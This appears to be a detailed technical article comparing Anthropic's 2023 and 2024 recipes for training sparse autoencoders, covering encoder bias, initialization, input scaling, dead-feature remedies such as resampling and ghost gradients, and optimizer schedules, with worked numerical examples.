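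The starting value of $b_d$ matters as much as the subtraction. The autoencoders that Simon and colleagues trained subtracted a learned bias, but it started at zero and had to move to the mean during training. When $\gamma$ was high, it moved so slowly that 75–90% of features were still dead after two million steps. Even so, subtracting $b_d$ can revive dead features in a way that the April encoder can't. A dead feature gets no gradient of its own, but the reconstruction error still trains $b_d$. If the encoder subtracts $b_d$, each change to it shifts the input of every feature, including the dead ones.

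The subtraction also changes the gradient for the encoder weights. If $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to a feature's value before ReLU, the gradient for that feature's weights is $\delta(x - b_d)$ in the 2023 form and $\delta x$ in the April form. For the input $(9, 1)$, these are $\delta(-1, 1)$ and $\delta(9, 1)$. The first lies along the direction in which this input differs from the rest of the data. The second lies mostly along the direction that all the data share, so a step along it raises or lowers the feature's response to almost every input.

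Rajamanoharan tested removing the pre-encoder bias and found only a small effect. Performance was slightly worse without the bias when Adam's beta1, which controls how quickly past gradients fade from its running average, was 0.99, and about the same when beta1 was zero. The DeepMind team kept the bias because they found no setting in which removing it helped. Anthropic's April recipe uses a beta1 of 0.9, which this test didn't cover.

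Anthropic didn't explain the removal when it described the April recipe. Two months earlier it had reported that rarely active features used the pre-encoder bias in a way that made them harder to activate, but it didn't connect the removal to that finding.

Practice outside Anthropic remained mixed. The baseline in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, from April 2024, still subtracts the decoder bias, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues left it out of their JumpReLU encoder that July. A SAELens tutorial from Decode Research combines the two recipes, using April's λ of 5 and a form of input scaling but still subtracting the decoder bias.

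### Starting weights

In 2023 Anthropic used PyTorch's default Kaiming uniform initialization, which draws each weight from a range that narrows as the number of inputs to the layer grows. For PyTorch's standard linear layer with 512 inputs, the range is −0.044 to 0.044, which gives each feature's encoder vector a length of about 0.58. The encoder and decoder weights are drawn independently, so the direction that activates a feature is at first unrelated to the direction it adds to the output. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. About half of the features active on any given input therefore initially move the reconstruction away from that input.

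The April recipe initializes the decoder vectors with random directions and the same length $r$, and sets $W_e = W_d^T$. At the start of training, each feature adds the same direction that activates it, so every active feature's contribution points at least partly towards the input.

A short calculation gives the size of the first reconstruction. With zero biases, about half of the $m$ features are active. A random direction captures on average $1/n$ of the input's squared length, and the encoder and decoder each contribute a factor of $r$. Averaged over the random directions,

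$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{r^2 m}{2n}\, x .$$

With 512 inputs, 131,072 features and $r = 0.1$, the initial reconstruction is about 1.28 times the input, which is a good start. Increasing the number of features to about a million with the same $r$ makes the reconstruction roughly ten times the input, and the squared error is then about 85 times the error from outputting zero.

The factor equals one when the length is $\sqrt{2n/m}$. For the 131,072-feature example, this length is 0.088, close to the 0.1 that Anthropic suggests for most cases. The full suggested range of 0.05 to 1 corresponds to 800 down to 2 features per input dimension. Anthropic did not derive its values this way, and says it set them "in an unprincipled way" based on $n$ and $m$.

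The formula does explain why, as Anthropic reported, the reconstruction loss at initialization rises with $m$. The team thought this might cause trouble at large enough $m$, and that a better initialization might let it stop clipping gradients. In January 2025 Anthropic initialized the encoder to $n/m$ times the decoder's transpose, which cancels the $m$ in the formula, and chose the encoder biases from a sample of the data. OpenMOSS, which maintains an open-source library for training SAEs, recommends searching over a grid of weight scales for the one with the lowest initial error. It also recommends starting the decoder bias at the geometric median, as Anthropic did in 2023, rather than at zero.

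### Why the encoder and decoder have separate weights

The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, but training can make the two differ from the first step, as it could in 2023. Cunningham's team kept them tied and, according to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, used a bias only in the encoder.

An autoencoder with tied weights can activate the wrong feature when two features have similar directions. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and suppose that only feature 1 is present, with strength 5. A tied encoder with zero biases computes an activation of 5 for feature 1 and 4 for feature 2, so the reconstruction is $(8.2, 2.4)$ instead of $(5, 0)$. A bias of $-4$ on feature 2 would remove the false activation here, but it would also reduce feature 2's activation by 4 whenever that feature was present.

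Separate encoder weights avoid this. With $w_1 = (1, -1.33)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1.67)$, each encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's. The activations are 5 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. Each encoder vector tilts away from the other feature's direction, which lowers its cosine similarity with its own decoder vector to 0.6. With more features than dimensions, an encoder cannot cancel every overlap, but it can reduce those that cause the most confusion.

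Bricken and colleagues found this pattern in their trained autoencoder. Three features responded to different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing binary data as characters. Their decoder vectors were similar, but their encoder vectors were further apart. Neel Nanda, whose replication on another one-layer model was published with the team's paper, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature without interference from similar ones, while the decoder has to represent the feature's actual direction. Anthropic's April notes keep the weights separate without adding to the original argument for doing so, and nothing in the new recipe weakens that argument.

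### One constant for the whole dataset

Before training, the April recipe multiplies every activation vector by a single number, chosen so that the average length is $\sqrt{n}$:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2}, \qquad x' = s x .$$

The target length is 22.6 for 512 dimensions and 64 for 4,096, so a typical coordinate has a size of around 1 in both cases. Anthropic says the purpose is to make the same λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

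Without scaling, the effect of λ depends on the units of the data, because multiplying the data by $s$ multiplies the squared error by $s^2$ but the L1 term only by $s$. A λ of 5 on data ten times larger therefore acts like a λ of 0.5 on the original data.

Activation lengths in real models vary at least this much. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, an independent forum post, shows that they vary widely between the layers of GPT-2 small, and that LLaMA-2 and Gemma have a similar problem. In the post's experiments, ordinary SAEs trained on every layer of GPT-2 with the same λ had very different L1 terms and sparsity. The post's method squashes each activation into the range from 0 to 1 and adds noise during training, which slightly increases reconstruction error. Scaling by a single constant, as Anthropic does, normalizes less, but it keeps the relative lengths of different tokens' activations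 and is easy to undo.

Scaling puts λ into common units but doesn't guarantee equal sparsity. In Anthropic's April results, a λ of 5 gave an L0 of 39 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model, and 33 on that model's residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. One possible reason is that the threshold for using a feature doesn't grow with the input's dimension. If a feature is alone on an input and its decoder vector has length one, it lowers the loss only if its strength is above λ/2, here 2.5. That is 11% of the average input length in 512 dimensions but 4% in 4,096. The same λ is equally strict at both sizes only if the larger model also spreads its activation over proportionally more features.

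Templeton and colleagues state the condition differently for Claude 3 Sonnet: the average *squared* length equals the dimension. The two conditions are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert x \rVert ,$$

so they agree exactly only if all the vectors are equally long. If the standard deviation of the lengths is 10% of their mean, the Sonnet constant is about 0.5% smaller than the April one. If half the vectors are three times as long as the rest, it is 11% smaller. Templeton and colleagues refer readers to the April notes for details, so the difference may just be loose wording. In January 2025 Anthropic again used the mean length.

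### Comparing λ between 2023 and 2024

Two changes make λ hard to compare across the recipes, the scaling of the inputs and the switch from a mean squared error to a summed one.

Anthropic's April run on the one-layer model, with λ at 5, shows how much the averaging matters. Its average L1 was 11.6 and its normalized squared error was 0.066. If the layer had 512 neurons, as in 2023, and the normalized error is a fraction of the input's squared length, which is about 512 after scaling, then the summed error is about $0.066 \times 512 = 34$ and the penalty is $5 \times 11.6 = 58$. The two terms are similar in size, so training has to balance them.

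Under the 2023 convention, the error term would be $34/512 = 0.066$, while a λ of 5 would give a penalty of 58. Switching off every feature would raise the error term to only about 1 and remove the penalty, so the best autoencoder at this λ would have no active features. Dividing λ by 512 would restore the April balance between the error term and the penalty.

A full conversion also needs the scaling constant. Multiplying the 2023 loss by $n$ turns the mean into a sum, and moving to scaled data brings in $s$:

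$$\lambda_{2024} = s\, n\, \lambda_{2023} = \frac{n^{3/2}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2}\,\lambda_{2023} .$$

Converting a 2023 λ to its April equivalent requires measuring the average length of the unscaled activations it was used on. On a 512-neuron layer, for example, a 2023 λ of 0.001 corresponds to an April λ of 2.9 if that length is 4, but 0.29 if it is 40.

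## Dead features: resampling, ghost gradients and the decision to use neither

A dead feature uses as much computation as a live one and adds nothing to the reconstruction. Anthropic addressed this in October 2023 by resetting dead features during training. In January 2024 it proposed an extra loss term to revive them, and by April it used neither method because less than 1% of its features died. In May it published an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet in which about 65% of the features were dead.

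### How L1 and ReLU kill a feature

Let $z_i$ be the value that feature $i$ passes to ReLU, and let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. With a summed squared error and a decoder vector of length one, the slope of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot r & \text{if } z_i > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i \le 0. \end{cases}$$

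An active feature therefore grows stronger only when $d_i \cdot r$ is greater than λ/2. Otherwise the penalty wins and the feature weakens.

If a feature's direction isn't yet useful, the L1 penalty almost always outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. In Anthropic's April 2024 run on a one-layer model, λ was 5 and the residual had a length of roughly 5.8 (assuming 512 neurons). The dot product of that residual with a random direction typically has a size of about 0.26, roughly a tenth of the 2.5 that the feature needs. Each time the feature activates, training therefore lowers its encoder bias and adjusts its encoder weights to make it less active on similar inputs.

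On inputs where the feature is silent, the slope is zero, so those inputs never raise its bias back up. The feature activates on fewer and fewer inputs until it activates on none. Its decoder vector then gets no gradient either, because that gradient is proportional to the feature's activation. The feature's own weights are now fixed, apart from a few last updates from Adam's running averages. If the encoder doesn't subtract a learned bias from its input, a feature that is silent on all of the data will stay silent.

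Features can also start out dead, as Simon and colleagues showed for data with a large mean, but in autoencoders trained on language models, most dead features die during training. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead features depended on the optimizer and rose with higher learning rates, smaller batches, longer runs, and more redundant data, such as many tokens from the same text.

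### Resampling in 2023

The main 2023 runs lasted a million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors in each batch. Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features four times, all in the first tenth of the run:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, which is about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
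3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the feature's new decoder vector.
5. Use the same input as the new encoder vector, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

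Suppose the random set holds only three inputs, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. The squared losses are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14, so the inputs are picked with probabilities 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. Probabilities proportional to the loss itself would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Squaring raises the worst input's share from 50% to about 64%, so more of the dead features are moved to inputs on which the autoencoder does badly.

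The factor of 0.2 keeps the activations of resampled features small. If live encoder vectors have an average length of 1, a resampled one has a length of 0.2. An input of length 5 in the same direction then gives an activation of 1, so the feature supplies only a fifth of that input and changes the existing reconstruction only slightly.

One weakness of resampling is that it copies the whole input, including the part the autoencoder already reconstructs. For example, the input $(4, 3)$ might combine a known feature along $(1, 0)$ with strength 4 and a missing one along $(0, 1)$ with strength 3. The autoencoder returns $(4, 0)$, leaving a residual of $(0, 3)$. Resampling gives the new feature the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is closer to the known feature than to the missing one. Training then has to turn the new feature towards $(0, 1)$ before the penalty kills it again. This may be one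 reason the old setup often produced nearly identical features in large autoencoders, though Anthropic did not say so.

Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of features that were probably interpretable. It also did better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights. Bricken and colleagues suggest a connection with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because some of their many random starting points happen to be good ones. Resampling would help in a similar way, by giving dead features another chance at a good starting point.

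Resampling still caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when it was done too often. The zero bias probably contributes to the spikes. A new feature with no bias activates weakly on every input that has a positive dot product with its encoder vector, not just on inputs like the one it copied. When thousands of features restart together, their small contributions add up.

In the main run, 168 of the 4,096 features (4.1%) were dead at the end, meaning they activated on none of 100 million tokens. Another 292 (7.1%) activated on fewer than one token in a million and had other odd properties. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis.

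### The ultralow-density cluster

A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of all the features in a run on a logarithmic scale, they often saw two humps. In one run, the humps were at about one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. The team called the lower-density hump the ultralow-density cluster. Almost none of its features were interpretable, while almost all of those in the other hump were.

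Resampling could not remove this cluster. A feature that is active on one token in ten million activates about ten times in 102 million tokens, so it is not counted as dead. It also dies very slowly, because it receives a gradient that could kill it only on steps when it is active. With 8,192 activations per batch, that happens about once every 1,200 steps. Longer runs did kill more of these features, so the count of dead features in a short run is too low. It leaves out many useless features that still activate occasionally.

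Nanda's replication had the same problem, but worse. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on a one-layer model's activations for 2 billion tokens. None of the features were completely dead, but about 60% were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them reduced the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

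The encoder vectors of these rare features were nearly the same. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average direction, and a single input activated 95% of the features. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions. In an autoencoder trained from another random seed, the rare features had almost the same average encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. Nanda then trained an autoencoder whose weights had to stay perpendicular to this direction, and it formed a new cluster around a different direction.

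A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these features were still dying. If training pushes many useless features to activate as rarely as possible, the best encoder vector for them puts nearly all of the data on its negative side. Because this vector depends only on the data, all of the dying features would converge on it. If another direction separates the data nearly as well, they would converge on that one once the first was forbidden.

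Anthropic's February 2024 account is similar and adds a mechanism. The team found that features in the ultralow-density cluster had almost all of their encoder weight on language model neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary features had similar weights on these neurons but also had large weights on others.

The pre-encoder bias explains why such weights help to silence a feature. Suppose a neuron's value is always close to 0.1 and the bias subtracts 0.4. The encoder then receives about −0.3 from that neuron on every input. A positive weight of 2 on it lowers $z_i$ by about 0.6 every time, just as a lower encoder bias would. When a gradient step reduces the feature's activation, it therefore lowers the encoder bias and increases these weights together. Other neurons don't provide this constant input, and training gradually pushes their weights towards zero.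 The remaining direction is set by the bias and the weakly active neurons, and is the same for every dying feature and every random seed.

The account explains the main pattern well, and Anthropic confirmed some of its implications on larger models, but it doesn't fit all of Nanda's observations. Nanda found that the shared direction was spread over many neurons, whereas Anthropic describes a small number. The rare features in Nanda's run also became more frequent after about 1.6 billion tokens, although dying features should become rarer. A bug had let the lengths of Nanda's decoder vectors drift, which may have affected this result.

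Anthropic concluded that the cluster consisted of features that the L1 penalty had nearly killed before they learned a useful direction, and was not a separate phenomenon. In very wide autoencoders, these features made up most of the dictionary, which hindered scaling the method up.

### Ghost gradients

Resampling replaces a dead feature's weights all at once. Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, instead give the feature a gradient at every step. The method counts a feature as dead once it has been silent for 2 million tokens. Let $D$ be the set of dead features. The extra loss term takes six steps to compute:

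1. Run the autoencoder as usual, and compute the residual $r$ and the reconstruction error.
2. Run it again with only the dead features, using an exponential in place of ReLU. The output is $g = \sum_{i \in D} e^{z_i} d_i$.
3. Multiply $g$ by a factor $s$ that makes it half as long as the residual.
4. Compute the squared difference between the residual and $sg$.
5. Multiply this difference by a factor $c$ that makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction error.
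6. Add the result to the total loss.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s g \rVert^2, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2 \lVert g \rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r - s g \rVert^2}.$$

The gradient calculation treats $s$ and $c$ as constants. Otherwise the term would be useless, because its value equals the ordinary reconstruction error whatever the dead features do.

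The method uses an exponential because its value and slope are positive everywhere. For a feature with $z_i = -3$, ReLU gives an activation and slope of 0, while the exponential gives 0.05 for both. The scaling in step 3 compensates for these small values. It also leaves the ghost output too short to match the residual, so making the dead features more active is often the easiest way to reduce the difference.

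Take a residual of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and a single dead feature with $z = -3$ and the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. The scaled ghost output is $(1.5, 2)$, which leaves a squared difference of 6.25, so $c$ is 4. The slope of the ghost loss with respect to $z$ is

$$-2c\,(r - sg)\cdot sg = -2 \cdot 4 \cdot 6.25 = -50 .$$

Gradient descent therefore raises $z$, and the feature moves towards activating.

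If the decoder vector is $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, at right angles to the residual, the scaled output is $(2, -1.5)$ and $c$ is 0.8. The slope is $+10$, so gradient descent pushes the feature further down. With one dead feature, $z$ rises only if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the residual is above one half, which is very unlikely for a random direction in a large space. But the ghost loss also trains the decoder vector and turns it towards the residual. A feature that begins in a useless direction has to turn before it can revive. This order is sensible because a feature that revived while pointing the wrong way would soon die again.

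Ghost gradients also turn a dead feature in the right direction, towards the residual. In the earlier example with the input $(4, 3)$, they turn it towards $(0, 3)$, whereas resampling gives it the direction of the whole input.

Anthropic reported that autoencoders trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, often none, and performed as well as or better than resampled ones with the same number of live features. The second pass roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic argued that this was still worthwhile for very large autoencoders, in which more than half of the features could die despite resampling. The compute needed to train an autoencoder with 100,000 features using resampling would train one with about 50,000 features using ghost gradients. If all 50,000 are alive, ghost gradients give more live features per unit of compute whenever resampling leaves more than half of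 the features dead.

### A useful bug and a failed replication

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients. The code had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the ordinary training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. Anthropic said it didn't understand well when or why the method worked.

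Rajamanoharan found a likely explanation for the bug while replicating the method at Google DeepMind. The ghost output always has half the length of the residual, so the dead features share a fixed total, and the gradient each one receives is inversely proportional to their number. A lone dead feature in a wide autoencoder gets an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if many others were dead, although it doesn't need a larger one. Marking all features as dead spreads the same total over the whole dictionary, which reduces these oversized updates.

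To correct this, Rajamanoharan multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead, for example by 0.1 when 10% are dead. This consistently improved the results and removed any benefit from treating all features as dead at the start. With the original loss, performance had kept improving as that initial period grew from zero to 100,000 steps, so the bug had apparently been compensating for a flaw in the formula.

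The original version of ghost gradients did better than no treatment in these experiments but typically worse than resampling, judged by loss recovered at a given L0. The corrected version roughly matched resampling. The models tested ranged from a single-layer model to Pythia 2.8B. Resampling did slightly better on the activations of MLP neurons, which Anthropic studied in its 2023 work, while ghost gradients worked better on the output of the MLP layer.

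Leaving out step 5 and keeping only the correction for the number of dead features made little difference. The exponential could also make training diverge, because a feature marked as dead would occasionally activate strongly, and the exponential turned a value of 20 into nearly 500 million. Capping the exponential at one solved this.

Ghost gradients took less extra compute than Anthropic had estimated. Each gradient step took 50% longer, but total training time rose by about 25% or less, because loading the data took a large share of the time. At 1.5 times the compute, the break-even point falls from 50% dead features to 33%. Google DeepMind still kept resampling as its default because it saw no compelling reason to switch.

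Anthropic had already withdrawn its recommendation of ghost gradients by the time these results appeared. In its March 2024 notes, the team wrote that other changes, including bug fixes, had lowered its training losses so much that several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. It also added notes to the January and February posts saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed. The team's reason was that ghost gradients had become redundant in a better recipe, and it did not claim that they do harm.

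### Under 1% dead with neither method

In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. Neither method had lowered the loss when the team tried it with the new setup. The team left open the possibility that resampling low-value features, rather than dead ones, would help.

Anthropic didn't say which change had kept the features alive, but several may have helped. The new recipe raises λ gradually from zero, so features have time to find a direction before the penalty is strong enough to kill them. Each encoder vector starts out equal to its decoder vector, so a feature is initially active on inputs it can help reconstruct. Removing the pre-encoder bias eliminated one of the ways dying features had become inactive. The norm-weighted penalty may also matter, as DeepMind's comparison of Gated SAEs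 suggested.

The figure of 1% is hard to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic kept changing its definition of a dead feature. With a shorter test period, more features count as dead, including some that are only rare. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently across tokens, the probability that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. The last two columns of the table give this probability for two densities.

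| Where the definition applies | Tokens without activity | Active on 1 token in 1 million | Active on 1 token in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 2023 | 102 million | practically 0 | 0.004% |
| Ghost gradients, January 2024 | 2 million | 14% | 82% |
| April recipe and Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 10 million | 0.005% | 37% |

Real features tend to activate several times in the same text and then not for a long while, so these numbers underestimate the chance of a long gap between activations. The differences between the definitions are still large. Ghost gradients acted on most of the ultralow-density cluster, which resampling left unchanged. They would also have acted on some rare but useful features.

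April's result is better than a direct comparison with 2023 suggests. The 4.1% of features counted as dead in the main 2023 run had been silent for 100 million tokens. April's test used 10 million tokens, and in the 2023 run it would also have counted some of the 7.1% of features in the ultralow-density group as dead, for a total between 4.1% and 11.2%. In April, fewer than 1% of all features were silent for the whole test, which also limits how many ultralow-density features could have remained. If 37% of the features with a density of one in ten million are silent for 10 million tokens, then features with that density can make up at most about 2.7% of the dictionary.

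### Claude 3 Sonnet

The death rate did not stay low at larger scale. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the April recipe and counted a feature as dead if it never activated across 10 million tokens. Their percentages are approximate, so the numbers of live and dead features calculated from them are too.

| Features trained | Dead | Dead features | Live features |
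|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 0.02 million | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

Larger dictionaries had more live features, but a smaller share of the features added at each step was alive. Going from 1 million to 4 million features added 3.1 million, of which about 1.7 million (54%) were alive. Going to 34 million added another 29.4 million, of which about 9 million (31%) were alive. The encoder computes activations for dead features as well as live ones, so by the end of training nearly two thirds of the largest encoder's computation went to dead features.

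This is hard to reconcile with the April notes. They reported less than 1% dead features without specifying the model or dictionary size, and the results they listed were for small models and 131,072 features. They also said the team had trained dictionaries of several million features "without issues", but this referred to the loss, which kept falling as dictionaries grew. The Sonnet autoencoder with 4 million features, which is in the same size range, had 35% dead features. The loss can keep falling while the share of dead features rises, as long as the number of live features also grows.

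Some of the features counted as dead may only have been rare. A dictionary of 34 million features should include some for very uncommon concepts, and a feature active on fewer than one token in 14 million is more likely than not to stay inactive throughout a test of 10 million tokens. This could account for part of the 65%, but Templeton and colleagues do not make this argument. They expected that improvements to training could reduce the number of dead features.

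Anthropic did not report trying resampling or ghost gradients on Claude 3 Sonnet. It had dropped both methods because neither lowered the loss, but it reached that conclusion when almost none of its features were dead, so there was little for either method to repair. With 21.8 million dead features, there was far more to repair. Reviving them might have added millions of useful features, or they might have died again because the training run was too short to learn such rare concepts. Nobody outside Anthropic can determine which, because Sonnet's activations are not public.

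Other laboratories kept using explicit remedies. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that Anthropic's largest autoencoder had only 12 million live features. They found that up to 90% of features could die without a remedy, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the reconstruction error, much as ghost gradients do.

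More recent experiments also suggest that even small dictionaries often need a remedy for dead features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that standard autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained without the auxiliary loss, ended with 61% to 83% of those features dead on the language model Qwen3-8B and 54% to 69% on Gemma 2 2B. With the auxiliary loss, almost none were dead, even with 65,536 features. These runs used only 50 million tokens and a different recipe from Anthropic's, so they don't contradict the April result. They show that a low death rate without any remedy depends on the rest of the recipe.

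*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses an auxiliary loss and still counts a feature as dead after 10 million activations without firing. No run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Resampling is also still in use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) combines it with other changes, including a different learning-rate schedule and new sparsity settings. Together, these substantially improved how well two standard designs recovered known features, so the gain can't be credited to resampling alone.

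Anthropic later went back to treating dead features directly. Its January 2025 recipe includes a small loss term that acts on their pre-activation values.

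## Training schedule, loss as the measure of progress, and the Claude 3 Sonnet run

By default, Anthropic's April 2024 recipe trains an autoencoder on at most a tenth of the data that the 2023 recipe used. It also changes the learning rate and λ during the run, both of which the 2023 recipe kept constant. In 2023 the team relied heavily on looking at features to judge improvements, but by April 2024 it relied on the training loss. In May it used the loss to plan its largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet.

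### The optimizer settings

| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Activation vectors used | about 8.2 billion | about 0.4 or 0.8 billion |
| Learning rate | no gain from annealing | 0.00005 by default, falling to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Gradient clipping | none given | total length at most 1 |
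| λ | constant | rises from 0 over the first 5% of steps, to 5 by default |

Both recipes use Adam. In April the team set beta1 to 0.9 and beta2 to 0.999, with no weight decay.

For the 2023 data, Bricken and colleagues ran the language model on 40 million texts and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that each batch mixed many texts. They used each vector at most once, which they considered important, and thought that more data made the features "sharper". The April recipe also includes shuffling, but the evidence for it is mixed. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* describes three runs without shuffling that seemed to do better than the best shuffled ones. The result surprised the post's author, who didn't recommend giving up shuffling based on a few short runs.

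A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of steps needed, up to a point called the critical batch size. Beyond that point, the extra data is mostly wasted. Anthropic believed its April batch sizes were below the critical batch size.

The same outside post gives Anthropic's 2023 learning rate as 0.001, which is twenty times April's default. At the start of training, though, the two rates change the decoder vectors by similar proportions, because April's vectors start out shorter. In 512 dimensions, a decoder vector of length 1 has entries of about 0.044, so a step of 0.001 changes them by about 2%. At April's typical starting length of 0.1, a step of 0.00005 changes them by about 1%. The difference becomes large only as April's vectors grow and the same step changes them by a smaller percentage.

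**Learning-rate decay.** Near the end of training, the noise in each batch keeps knocking the weights away from their best values. Take one weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, and suppose that noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects each gradient. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the variance $V$ of the weight settles where

$$V = (1 - \eta h)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h},$$

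and the average excess loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}hV$, is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. A high learning rate gets the weights near their targets quickly but leaves them jittering around the targets. Lowering the rate to zero at the end removes most of the jitter without slowing the rest of the run. Adam's arithmetic is different, but the same tradeoff applies.

By this reasoning, annealing (lowering the learning rate during training) should have helped in 2023 too. Bricken and colleagues found that lower learning rates, given enough steps, produced a lower loss and more real features, but that annealing gave no further gain. The difference may be due to batch size. April's batches are a half or a quarter as large as those in 2023, so $\sigma^2$ is two to four times as high and there is more jitter to remove. Anthropic didn't explain the difference or publish a test of the decay alone.

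The April recipe clips gradients. If the gradient of all the weights together has a length above 1, the recipe scales it down to 1 without changing its direction. This prevents an occasional extreme batch from causing one oversized Adam step followed by many undersized ones. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch produces a gradient of 50. Without clipping, Adam's average gradient jumps to $0.9 + 5 = 5.9$ and its average squared gradient to $0.999 + 2.5 = 3.5$, so the next step is $5.9/\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 3.2 times the usual size. The average gradient recovers within a few dozen steps, but the average squared gradient takes thousands, and after a thousand steps the weight's updates are still only 72% of their usual size.

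The January 2025 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread improves the starting weights but still clips gradients to 1. It keeps the Adam settings and the decay over the last 20% of steps, but raises the learning rate to 0.0002 and the batch size to 32,768.

**Raising λ from zero.** In a default run, λ increases linearly from 0 to 5 over the first 10,000 steps. At the start, about half of the features are active on any input, or about 65,000 in a dictionary of 131,072. The penalty has to deactivate nearly all of them. At the end of the April run on a one-layer model, an average of 39 features were active per input.

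Suppose that a feature's direction has an average dot product of 0.5 with the residual early in training. If λ were 5 from the first step, the dot product would have to exceed λ/2, or 2.5, for the feature to grow stronger, so the penalty would immediately start pushing its activation towards zero. With the gradual increase, λ/2 doesn't reach 0.5 until step 2,000. By then, at a batch size of 4,096, training has used about 8 million activation vectors, and the feature's direction has had a chance to turn towards something useful.

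A learning-rate warm-up, by contrast, makes the first steps smaller. In the outside post, the learning rate started at a tenth of its normal value and rose over 1,000 steps, both at the start of training and after each resampling. This improved the loss recovered in autoencoders with 131,072 features. Anthropic's April notes describe no learning-rate warm-up, and their recipe doesn't resample, so it has no mid-run restarts for a warm-up to ease.

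Other researchers have adopted much of this schedule. The sample run in the SAELens documentation from Decode Research uses a batch size of 4,096, an L1 warm-up and a learning-rate decay over the last 20% of steps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, uses the same Adam settings and lowers the learning rate to zero over the final third of training.

### Beta1 and pruning

Anthropic recommended two other changes in February 2024 and withdrew them a month later. One was to set Adam's beta1 to zero. With beta1 at 0.99, Adam chooses the direction of a step by averaging roughly the last 100 gradients. At 0.9 it averages roughly the last 10, and at zero it uses only the current one.

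Averaging gradients over many steps may be harmful when features can die. If a feature's last gradients push it towards inactivity, Adam keeps pushing after the feature has stopped activating. At a beta1 of 0.99 the average gradient takes 69 steps to fall by half, at 0.9 it takes about 7, and at zero the push stops at once. This mechanism is a guess, but it is consistent with *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), which reports that a beta1 of zero reduced the number of dead features in larger autoencoders. The survey also notes that Anthropic's April recipe nonetheless uses 0.9.

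In *Progress Update #1*, Rajamanoharan compared beta1 values of 0 and 0.99 at three sites in a two-layer model. A value of 0 typically gave a better tradeoff between loss recovered and L0, and he found no case where it was worse. Google DeepMind made 0 the default but adopted none of Anthropic's other February recommendations. By then Anthropic had reported that choosing between 0 and 0.99 no longer made a difference in its own setup.

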